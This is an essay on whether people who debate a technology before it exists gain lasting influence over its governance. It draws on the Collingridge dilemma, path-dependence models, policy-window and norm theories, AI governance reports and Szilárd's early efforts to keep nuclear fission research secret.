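# Early debate on distant technologies and influence over how they are governed

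## The question and how it can be tested

Most rules for a technology come after people have started to use it. For a few technologies, a small number of scientists, engineers, lawyers and diplomats began debating the rules before the technology worked or before anyone sold it. People in that position often believe they have unusual influence. They think that because the field is small, no law exists and no industry has money at stake, a paper or a weekend meeting might do more to shape the eventual rules than a large campaign could twenty years later. Whether they are right matters to anyone deciding whether to work on a technology that is decades away or wait until its problems are visible.

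An early participant is someone who took part in public or expert debate on a technology before it worked or was in use. Governance means the laws, treaties, standards, funding rules and professional norms that steer a technology.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that early participants settle the rules and the rules stay settled. The weak form is that being early only improves the chance of setting the terms of later debate. One well-documented case in which a capable group spoke early, said clearly what it wanted and got nothing would refute the strong form. A dozen such cases might not refute the weak form, because it is a claim about odds. Testing it requires comparing what early effort achieved with what the same effort would have achieved later, which nobody can observe.

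Influence is the difference that someone's participation made to governance. It is disproportionate when it exceeds what the same effort by people of the same standing would have produced later. The comparison holds standing constant because early success may be due to standing rather than timing. For example, a famous physicist might persuade a president to change a policy only because presidents listen to famous physicists, in which case the physicist could have had the same influence later.

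Early participants rarely draft statutes, so much of any influence they have probably comes through framing, the choice of what counts as the problem, who is responsible for it and which remedies people consider. Fred Turner's history of the internet, which Leach (2026) draws on in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, gives an example. The internet's early American promoters took their dislike of hierarchy and bureaucracy from the 1960s counterculture and described the network as an open "electronic frontier". Turner found that by the end of the 1990s, members of Congress and the boards of large companies were describing it the same way, and legislators who think of the internet as a frontier will ask different questions than if they thought of it as a telephone company.

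Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because it has become hard to change, even when a better one is known. It is one possible result of path dependence, where an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. A rule that lasts a long time is not necessarily locked in, since each new generation may have reviewed it and agreed with it.

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an argument that resembles the weak claim. He considered separately the different kinds of work to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). He argued that course setting, meaning the choice of a field's direction, is worth more early, because a large effort is hard to redirect once it is under way. But the further away a problem is, the more likely it is that work on it will be misdirected, which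 he calls nearsightedness, so some work is better left until later. On this view, whether earlier is better depends on what the early people were trying to do.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing matters comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out his argument. To avoid a technology's harms, someone must know that the harms exist or are coming, and someone must be able to change the technology to avoid them. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. This is the information problem. Once the effects are plain, control "has become costly and slow", which is the power problem. Together, these two problems make up the Collingridge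 dilemma.

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in the fuel or the effects on social life. Decades later the harms were well known, but by then too much depended on the car for it to be changed easily. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Other technologies come to rely on the first one, so changing it means changing them too.

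People who want to act early sometimes cite the dilemma, though only half of it supports them. The power problem implies that early participants can still make changes, but the information problem implies that they will not know which changes to make.

Collingridge's remedy was to keep decisions correctable (his word was "corrigible"), because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He held that people make decisions about new technologies under ignorance, meaning that they cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. A decision is highly correctable when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage before they undo it. He regarded choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open as equivalent advice. In practice, this favours many small units over a few huge ones,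 and counts against anything with a long lead time, high capital costs or its own specialised infrastructure. He accepted that such flexibility is usually expensive.

Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that later writers have mostly kept Collingridge's dilemma but dropped his remedy. They compared his books with the literature on "responsible innovation", a movement in research policy that asks scientists and funders to consider social effects from the start, and found many citations of him but little engagement with his arguments. On their reading, he cared less about foresight at the outset than about whether decisions at every stage are open, inclusive, incremental, flexible and reversible. He wanted scrutiny of old technologies to continue for as long as debate was possible, and he distrusted experts who dominate a field.

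Suppose a group of early participants gets a clause into a treaty and the clause is still there fifty years later. That is a clear success by the standard of the strong claim, but it may be a failure by Collingridge's standard if the clause survived only because nobody could alter it.

Croy identifies a weakness in Collingridge's remedy. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and early on nobody can say how much correctability is worth paying for. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either. So following the advice to stay flexible requires some of the prediction that Collingridge said was unavailable. Croy thinks that knowledge comes by degrees and that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, also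 complain that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean.

Experience since 1980 also counts against the dilemma in its most extreme form. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares the dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, and treats the tension between knowledge and control as real and widespread but not disabling. New machines often do harm in familiar ways that regulators already understand, such as through exhaust gases. Regulation tends to start late and then catch up, as it did with cars, where millions of dirty ones came before the clean ones. If people who get involved late regularly obtain rules that work, being early is less of an advantage than the dilemma suggests. The article adds that catching up does not help where the damage is sudden or irreversible.

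Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, made the case for early choice in the essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), published in the same year as Collingridge's book. He wrote that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists" when people first introduce a technique. Afterwards the choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and the original flexibility vanishes "for all practical purposes". He compared innovations to the founding of a state, which sets a framework for generations. He also observed that the people present when such choices are made differ in power and awareness, so they do not all have the same latitude.

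There are two reasons to be cautious about applying Winner's sentence to early debate. He was writing about the first introduction of physical systems such as bridges and harvesting machines, while participants in early debate speak before that point and mostly about rules. Some of his own examples also fit the sentence badly, because they involve late changes, which were expensive but possible. Engineers added electronic sorters to the mechanical tomato harvester after its basic form was complete, and by his account this changed the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming. Disabled people in the United States organised in the 1970s against buses and buildings that shut them out, and designers began to rebuild things that had looked fixed.

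### Five questions

Six technologies have enough of a record to test the claim: nuclear fission, deep seabed mining, recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms), molecular nanotechnology (the proposed building of objects atom by atom), advanced AI, and mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). The same five questions apply to each.

1. How far ahead did the participants speak? Since Collingridge left "early" vague, the answer has to be in years before the technology first worked or came into use.
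2. What did they want? Statements from the time are better evidence than memoirs, in which people tend to have wanted what they got.
3. What did governments, funders or professional bodies adopt? A framing can succeed where every specific proposal fails.
4. Would it have happened anyway?
5. How long did it last, and did it last through lock-in or through continuing agreement?

The fourth question is what would have happened if the early participants had said nothing. It is the hardest of the five, and no archive answers it directly, but there is some indirect evidence. If several people with no contact proposed the same rule within a few years of each other, then no single one of them was necessary. If officials already had their own reasons to act, the early participants may have supplied only the wording. But a final text sometimes contains an odd detail that only one group had argued for,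 which is hard to explain without that group. Comparing two countries with similar technology and different early debates would give even better evidence, where such a pair exists.

A case supports the strong claim only if the participants got roughly what they had asked for, they would not have got it otherwise, and it lasted. A case supports the weak claim if the participants changed the agenda and they could not have done so as easily ten years later.

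### Why famous cases mislead

Anyone who picks cases from memory will pick those in which the early debate seems to have mattered, because that is usually why people remember them. The sample will then leave out debates that had no effect.

Leaded petrol shows how this happens. In 1921 the laboratory of Charles Kettering, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. According to the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons* reports, many experts warned of the likely health effects at a one-day public hearing in the United States in 1925. An alcohol additive was available that worked equally well, and experts judged it cleaner, but American industry chose lead and the rest of the world followed. The fuel was already on sale by 1925, so the critics were not early participants in the strict sense, though they spoke decades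 before the main damage. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* reports that several well-known books on the oil business, including Daniel Yergin's *The Prize*, leave out both the discovery and the dispute. Specialists in the history of technology know the story, but someone who listed early debates from general reading would probably miss it, and would then overestimate how often early warnings succeed.

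In the same episode, someone on the other side did gain early and lasting influence. Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, and for several decades nearly all research on leaded petrol came from the industry or from scientists it paid. As Genus and Stirling recount, Kehoe's findings came to determine an official threshold for safe exposure that was wrong. Collingridge's readers call the domination of a field by a few experts the "Kehoe problem". People who are involved early may well gain influence even when they are wrong.

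A second distortion arises because later groups can benefit from overstating a founder's influence. An agency under attack benefits from tracing its rules to a respected scientist. A profession that wants to keep self-governance, meaning rules written and applied by the people who develop the technology, benefits from a story in which its founders regulated themselves well. Campaigners on a new technology need a precedent to show donors. The founder's credit can grow with each retelling even if nobody lies. Collingridge is a small example. Judged by citation counts, he was a major influence on responsible innovation, but Genus and Stirling read the citing papers and found that they used little of his thinking.

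### The AI Impacts survey

One way around the problem is to collect cases by a fixed procedure and score them all the same way. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects and consequences of advanced AI, tried this on a small scale in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). The researcher Rick Korzekwa looked for past efforts that resembled current work on AI risk, in which people tried to address a severe and complicated problem decades in advance, with little scientific support and no feedback on whether the attempt was working. The group collected 20 leads from internet searches, friends and colleagues, and a bounty. Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each, scored it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, and combined the scores into a weighted average.

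| Criterion | What a high score means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | The action came long before the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | People had little chance to learn from mistakes on the way | 10 |
| Complexity of prediction | The solution rested on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | No past threat offered a solution to reuse | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was grave and global | 2 |
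| Scientific concern | The wider scientific community did not share the worry | 2 |
| Specificity | The solution had little use outside this threat | 2 |

The average score was 5.6 out of 10. The highest-scoring new case, early action on antibiotic resistance, received 7.11. That was below the 7.24 Korzekwa gave to a reference case, the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempt to keep nuclear research secret before the Second World War. Eleven cases scored above the other reference case, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. One lead, a 2006 conference on cryptography that could resist quantum computers, yielded too little information to score.

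Korzekwa calls the ratings highly uncertain. He gave each case a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate, and the high estimate was on average 80% larger than the low one. More than half of the cases had a high estimate above Szilárd's best guess. The order of the list therefore means little, and the finding that no case rated above Szilárd's applies only to the best guesses.

The feedback scores are more informative. They averaged 3.8, and no case scored above 7, so people who seemed to be working without feedback usually had something to learn from. The Swiss planned their wartime mountain fortress while watching other countries fight, and the planners for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. Korzekwa leaves open whether feedback is common everywhere or AI is a rare exception. At least in the cases he studied, Collingridge's information problem was less severe than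 the 1908 car example suggests.

The survey scored foresight rather than influence, and none of its seven criteria measures whether an action worked. Lead time and lack of feedback carry 30 of the 44 points of weight, so an action taken early and without feedback could score well even if it achieved nothing. In the top new case, Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, used his 1945 Nobel lecture to warn that careless use would breed resistant microbes. Korzekwa could not say what effect the warning had. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who began campaigning against leaded petrol some forty years after the 1925 hearing, was on the winning side but scored 3.74, near the bottom, because he was responding to a harm already under way.

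## Why being early could matter, and why it could fail to

Fleming's early warning about resistant microbes was correct, but it may have changed nothing. A remark made today can affect a law twenty years from now only through some mechanism, and social scientists have described several. An early choice may attract support because it came first. A finished proposal may go unused until politicians want one. A handful of campaigners may win over enough governments for the rest to follow. Officials with a problem they do not understand may turn to the specialists who have studied it longest. The order of events matters for its own sake only in the first case, known as increasing returns. The other mechanisms favor people who are prepared, persistent or trusted, which early participants often are but latecomers can be too.

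### Increasing returns

Some options become more valuable as more people choose them, which economists call increasing returns. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, illustrated this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) with an island where cars arrive all at once and no law fixes the side of the road. Drivers start out on both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, it becomes the safer choice, and soon everybody uses it. Arthur pointed out that the winning side need not be the better one, and that nobody could have predicted it from what drivers wanted. He added that something as small as a dog running into the road may have decided it, and that once the habit has formed, a modest reward for switching sides will persuade almost nobody.

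His formal model has two technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive in random order. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and each purchase makes that technology a little better for later buyers. Suppose that buyers who prefer B initially rate it ten points above A, and that each purchase adds one point to the technology bought. While the two technologies stay roughly level, everyone buys their favourite. Once A leads by more than ten buyers, those who prefer B buy A too, and B never sells again. A small subsidy for B could have changed the outcome before that point, but a later one has to be large enough to close the whole gap.

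Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads because suitable dam sites run out. Arthur showed that in such cases early accidents average out and market shares become predictable. This argument for early influence therefore works only if rules have increasing returns, like the island's traffic. Arthur's working paper took six years and 14 rewrites to get published, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), added that foresight can make lock-in worse, since people who try to guess what others will choose may all adopt the expected winner.

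### An urn of coloured balls

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied the idea to politics and explained it with a Pólya urn. A large urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The final proportion of red could be anything from almost none to almost all, but in any one urn it settles down because later balls change the mixture less than earlier ones did.

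If r of the n balls are red, the next draw is red with probability r/n. The expected number of red balls therefore rises to r + r/n, while the total rises to n + 1. The expected share of red after the draw is (r + r/n)/(n + 1), which simplifies to r/n, the share before it. The same holds for every later draw, so red's expected share in the long run equals its current share.

If someone adds one red ball to an urn of N balls, half of them red, red's expected final share rises from 1/2 to (N/2 + 1)/(N + 1), a gain of 1/(2(N + 1)).

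| Balls in the urn, half of them red | Gain in red's expected share from one extra red ball | Extra red balls needed to bring that share to two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 points | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 points | 5 |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 points | 500 |

Someone who arrives when the urn holds 100 balls needs to add 50 to shift the mix as much as a single ball would have at the start. The balls are identical, so the early ball's disproportionate influence comes only from its timing. The advantage arises because the urn holds few balls at the start, and the feedback preserves it. If a coin toss decided the colour of each new ball, an urn that began with two red balls and one blue would on average be 50.5% red by the time it held 100. Under Pólya's rule, the average stays at 66.7%.

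The average doesn't guarantee the result in any one urn, though. Blue still ends up with the majority in a quarter of urns that start with two red balls and one blue. If politics works anything like this, the strong claim is already doubtful.

The calculation also assumes that no newcomer adds balls to the urn. If 60 of the 100 balls are red after many draws and a newcomer adds 900 blue ones, red's expected share drops from 60% to 6%. Industries and governments that come late to a technology can bring money and staff on that scale. Eric Drexler, the first promoter of molecular nanotechnology, lost control of the field to such latecomers. The technologies whose rules matter most are also the most likely to attract them.

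Pierson treats the urn as a special case because the odds of drawing each color exactly match its current share of the balls. He thinks a model with only two possible end states is probably closer to many path-dependent social processes. In such a model, as in Arthur's, one extra ball can determine the end state near the tipping point but has almost no effect far from it.

### Whether politics works like the urn

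Arthur traced increasing returns to four sources: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and the wish to back the eventual winner. Pierson, following the economic historian Douglass North, finds all four in political institutions. For example, a government pays once to set up an agency that licenses a new technology. Companies then learn its forms, courts and insurers borrow its definitions, and people plan on it still being there in ten years. Each of these makes a rival scheme harder to switch to than it would have been on the first day.

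Politics also lacks some of the ways out that markets offer, since citizens have to obey laws they dislike, while dissatisfied workers can change employer. Whoever gains authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour. Politicians have short time horizons, most political institutions favour the status quo, and results are so hard to measure that people may not notice a mistake. Pierson extends the argument to ideas, saying that people who deal with a confusing subject rely on "mental maps", absorbing the facts that fit and filtering out the rest. If he is right, an early framing could outlast all the proposals that came with it.

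His evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He cites Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population, or 0.5% for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it when Skocpol counted. But the list includes only groups that had already grown very large, and more than half of the 40 did not stay above the mark for fifty years.

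A government can also change an established convention by law. Swedes drove on the left until September 1967, when the whole country switched to the right because parliament had decided to change the rule. No driver could have made that switch alone, and a subsidy would not have produced it. In this respect, a law is easier to change than a convention, as long as someone with the power to change it wants to.

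### The QWERTY dispute

The typewriter keyboard is the usual example of lock-in preserving a bad choice. The economic historian Paul David told the story in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The layout dates from the 1870s, when its designers were trying to stop the type bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout that offices used, so offices kept buying machines with it, even after better machines no longer jammed. In the 1930s August Dvorak, an American educational psychologist, patented a layout meant to be faster. Hardly anyone switched, although in US Navy experiments that David cited, the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of work.

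*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, re-examined the evidence. It found that the Navy experiments lacked proper controls and that Dvorak, then a naval officer and an expert in time-and-motion studies, may well have been involved in them. A more careful study for the federal government in 1956 contradicted the Navy's results. Typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to match their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak's layout. When they and a group of QWERTY typists then trained further, the QWERTY typists improved more. Dvorak's supporters accuse the researcher who ran the 1956 study of bias. QWERTY had also beaten several rival keyboards in the 1880s and 1890s, when manufacturers were competing hard. IIASA still presents it as an inefficient layout that won.

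QWERTY has lasted, but people disagree about whether a clearly better layout was available. Liebowitz and Margolis, who doubt that one was, seem to have the stronger case. A standard can last just as long when it is good enough not to be worth replacing as when its users are locked in.

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis generalised their objection. According to Pierson, they argued that path dependence matters only where someone could have known better at the time, and that markets rarely make such avoidable mistakes because investors profit from backing whatever will be superior in the long run. Pierson answers that nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital for a better regulator. That seems right, and it means that politics lacks this safeguard against mistakes. But he concedes that whether someone could have known better is probably the right test for practical policy, and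 the Collingridge dilemma implies that early participants often could not have.

### How long a close vote matters

Better evidence about laws comes from comparing policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Zach Freitas-Groff, then a doctoral economist at Stanford, did this for more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. The abstract of his paper appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He counted a vote as close if it fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Luck plays a large part in such votes, so the policies that passed and those that failed should be alike on average in other respects, and a later difference between them is probably an effect of the vote.

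Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, many of which had passed at a later attempt. Assuming that passing a policy never stops it from existing later, roughly four in ten policies would be in force whether or not they passed the original vote, two in ten would not be in force either way, and the vote determined whether the other four were in force.

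This seems to be strong evidence that early choices last, though Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to people no longer paying attention after the referendum, rather than to increasing returns. He found no evidence that policies build their own support over time or that voters change their minds in response to them. A law can therefore survive without lock-in or continuing agreement, because nobody has looked at it again. Policies that drew more public interest persisted somewhat less, so early rules for a technology may be less likely to last if the technology later becomes famous.

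The study measures the effect of winning a vote, but people who debate an unbuilt technology rarely have a vote to win. It also concerns proposals that split the electorate in half. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect after a century was about a quarter lower for proposals with more than 55% support, since they would probably have passed eventually. He also found that failed bills in Congress often came back in weaker form. A policy can also remain law long after it has stopped doing anything useful.

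Defeated local proposals also return. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same method to votes on preserving land. Municipalities where a proposal barely failed held, on average, about 0.5 more referendums than those where one barely passed.

### Proposals that wait for a window

A proposal can be revived only if somebody has kept it under discussion. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, built a theory of policymaking around this idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after several years of interviewing people in Washington who worked on health and transport. He described three streams that run largely independently. In the first, people notice problems, often because of a crisis or a new statistic. In the second, specialists propose and revise solutions. The third, politics, consists of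 elections, changes of administration and swings in the national mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes legislators willing to act. They want a proposal at once, so they take one that already exists.

Kingdon's specialists spend years on what he called "softening up", writing papers, testifying at hearings and repeating an idea until it no longer sounds odd. The ideas that survive look workable, suit other specialists' values and seem likely to fit the budget and be accepted by the public. When a policy window opens, a policy entrepreneur, someone willing to put time and reputation into a proposal, presents it as a solution to a current problem.

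One of his cases is the health maintenance organisation, whose members pay a fixed fee in advance for all their medical care. Such schemes had existed in the United States for decades. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted a way to hold down medical costs, and Paul Ellwood, a doctor from Minneapolis, offered it the old idea under this new name. Congress passed a law on these organisations in 1973. The people who invented prepaid care were early, but Ellwood had most of the influence on that law because he proposed the idea when the administration was looking for one.

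Starting early helps only to the extent that preparing a proposal takes longer than the time between the problem becoming obvious and the opportunity to influence policy ending. If competent people can draft a decent statute in six months and the opportunity lasts a year, starting twenty years ahead gains nothing. Twenty years may be about right if the proposal needs a new field of measurement or a generation of officials who find it normal. Drafting early for a distant technology also creates extra work, because someone has to revise the draft each time the technology turns out differently than expected.

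### Campaigners and experts

No single legislature makes international rules, so campaigners have to persuade governments more or less one by one. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how this can succeed. A norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour, begins with norm entrepreneurs, people who name an issue and insist that current practice is wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw the wounded left on the battlefield of Solferino in 1859. Five years later, governments signed the first Geneva Convention. Persuasion is slow until about a third of states have accepted the norm, including some whose refusal would wreck it. Then comes a cascade, in which governments join because others have and because they care about their standing. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

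Landmines are their clearest recent example. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The tipping point works much like the barrier in Arthur's model. It implies that effort just before the cascade achieves more than the same effort many years earlier or a year later, although early campaigners may still be necessary.

The one-third figure warrants some caution because it comes from norms that spread, and campaigns that stalled at a tenth of the world's governments leave less to study. Finnemore and Sikkink also stress that a new norm always has to compete with existing norms and interests. Even when no law addresses a technology, then, early participants have less freedom to shape its rules than they tend to think. They also have no victims to point to, which is a handicap but apparently doesn't rule out success, since governments agreed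 in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had put them into general use.

In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field, who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He argued that governments turn to such networks when they are uncertain, and that the experts tell them what the problem is and, often, what their own interests are. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where they remain influential after the original uncertainty has passed. Haas had earlier traced this process in the plan to clean up the Mediterranean, which gave marine scientists a place in several governments. Those scientists then pushed their governments towards stricter pollution controls.

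Expert networks probably suit early participants best of the four mechanisms, because officials know least at the start. But a network needs recognised competence and broad agreement, which are hard to establish in a field that does not exist yet. It is also unclear whether experts change ministers' views or ministers choose advisers who already agree with them. Experts can also be influential and wrong, as Kehoe was during his long dominance of research on lead.

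### Ord on what to do early

This leaves open what an early participant should spend time on. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord approached the question by asking how the value of an hour's work depends on when it is done. He gave nearsightedness as a reason to wait, since early work may be misdirected, others might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. He gave course setting and three further considerations as reasons to work early.

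Self-improvement, such as education or a lasting gain in political influence, brings benefits for longer if it happens sooner. Growth means investing money or recruiting people so that more work gets done later. Ord suggested that an hour of early recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of later labour, until the movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest. Serial depth applies when the stages of a task must follow one another, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most.

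His numbers are rough, and he gave no calculations for them. He thought it "quite plausible" that research on a specific risk could have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later, and that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He concluded that course setting, self-improvement, growth and gathering general resources (money, advocates, political influence) belong early, and that most direct work on a problem belongs later, with some allowance for serial depth. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, makes a subject academically respectable or keeps a movement from drifting into abstraction.

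In governance, drafting a treaty article would count as direct work and choosing a framing as course setting. Nearsightedness affects course setting too, because people cannot tell which direction is right without knowing which problem will matter, and an error of direction grows with the movement. Ord's own example avoids this difficulty because it shifts from specialised labour to labour that can serve many purposes, which is close to Collingridge's advice to keep options open. A group that uses its early years to settle on one detailed picture of a future technology gives up that flexibility, and Ord's factor of ten may then magnify the harm if the picture is wrong.

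His advice also fits poorly with Kingdon's findings. A movement with money and allies but no draft proposal may have nothing to offer when a policy window opens. General resources keep their value only if the people who hold them can turn them into a proposal in time.

### The internet as a precedent

The case for acting early has since reached a state government. In September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on the most capable AI models, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three senior academics and policy experts to lead a study of how to govern such models. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out three months before California enacted a law on the subject. The report describes itself as scholarly work that takes no side on any particular bill. One of its eight principles is that early design choices are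 critical "because they shape future technological and policy trajectories", and it adds that policy windows do not stay open indefinitely.

Their evidence for this is the internet. Its first protocols were designed for a small community of users who trusted one another, with little attention to security. In 1976 researchers in *ACM Computing Surveys* listed 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000 and suggested ways to make systems safer. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that was meant to count the machines on the network, but it got out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the flaws were effectively locked in by the time the network became commercial.

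They put the cost to the United States at millions of dollars a year, but in the next sentence they put consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars for the United States. Neither figure shows how much of the damage a better early design would have prevented. They also don't ask whether a more secure network would have spread as widely, though they credit the same early decisions with the internet's enormous benefits. "Locked in" is also too strong, because engineers later added encryption on top of the old protocols, and eavesdroppers now can't read most web traffic. Adding it took decades and was expensive, as Collingridge would have predicted.

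The idea of a single early window does not fit Kingdon's theory well either, because in his theory windows open repeatedly, often after a disaster. The Morris worm made national news nearly two decades after the network's first machines connected, and it gave reformers as good an opening as they were likely to get. But according to Bommasani and colleagues, policymakers kept responding to individual incidents and did not change the structure.

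The example supports the claim that early design lasts, but it gives much less support to the claim that early debate matters, because the people who warned about security while the network was small had almost no effect on it. The engineers who wrote the protocols had the lasting influence, because they were building the network. In 1976 they were still working on the protocols that the internet would adopt, so a critic who wanted a safer network would probably have done better to join them than to publish a warning.

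## Physicists and the control of nuclear fission, 1933–1946

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, warned about nuclear weapons before anybody knew how to make one, and later helped to make them. He reached England in 1933 as a refugee from the Nazis and began to wonder how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He realised that if a nucleus struck by one particle gave off two, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would grow at every step. Nobody then knew of an element that would sustain such a chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, about five years later, in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

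### A secret patent

Szilárd wanted some control over how people used his idea, and a patent was the only means a scientist had. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilárd took one out and persuaded the British government to keep it secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he suggested to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He expected resistance, because action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". In 1980 Collingridge published the same thought as a general dilemma.

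Britain's leading physicists were unreceptive. They thought secrecy had no place in science and suspected that Szilárd wanted the patent for money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. Parts of the patent were also wrong, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). By December 1938 Szilárd had tried several elements without success, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent in the same month that fission was discovered in Berlin. AI Impacts later used his foresight as a benchmark, but a sensible committee would probably have rejected his plan on the evidence available in 1935.

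### The campaign to stop publication

Szilárd had moved to the United States by January 1939, when he heard about fission on a visit to Princeton. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons, if any, a splitting uranium nucleus released, since these could split further nuclei. Szilárd wanted physicists to keep the answer secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it might kill you. Szilárd later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst.

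On 2 February Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was the only other one doing a similar experiment, and said he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission and did not mention secrecy. No cable had arrived by the time the French group published its finding, in March, that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same and had agreed to delay their own papers. Fermi now thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilárd disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons fission releases.

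He and his friends then proposed a scheme that addressed scientists' fear of losing credit. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to record who had been first, but the editors would hold back publication. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists quickly supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, joined. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, agreed despite doubting that it would work.

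Joliot refused, and Weart reports that his colleagues recalled several reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science, and the group needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They expected private copies to leak. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official American account from 1945, instead attributes the refusal to a letter that had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

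If the colleagues remembered correctly, Szilárd was held back more by his lack of standing than by a lack of time. He had been thinking about chain reactions for six years, but he had no job and belonged to no institution. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

Columbia published its results in April. George Pegram, the head of physics there, decided to publish partly because Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. That physicist was part of the scheme and had promised to keep quiet.

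Physicists continued to publish fission research freely for about another year. In April 1940 Gregory Breit, another American physicist, proposed a committee to control publication, and self-censorship soon became fairly complete. Physicists withheld some of their most useful results. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor to work, and Louis Turner of Princeton had realised that reactors could make plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner asked Szilárd whether to publish, which suggests that the failed campaign had at least changed what physicists worried about. German physicists stopped working on carbon because of a misleading measurement, and publishing Fermi's figure might have exposed the mistake.

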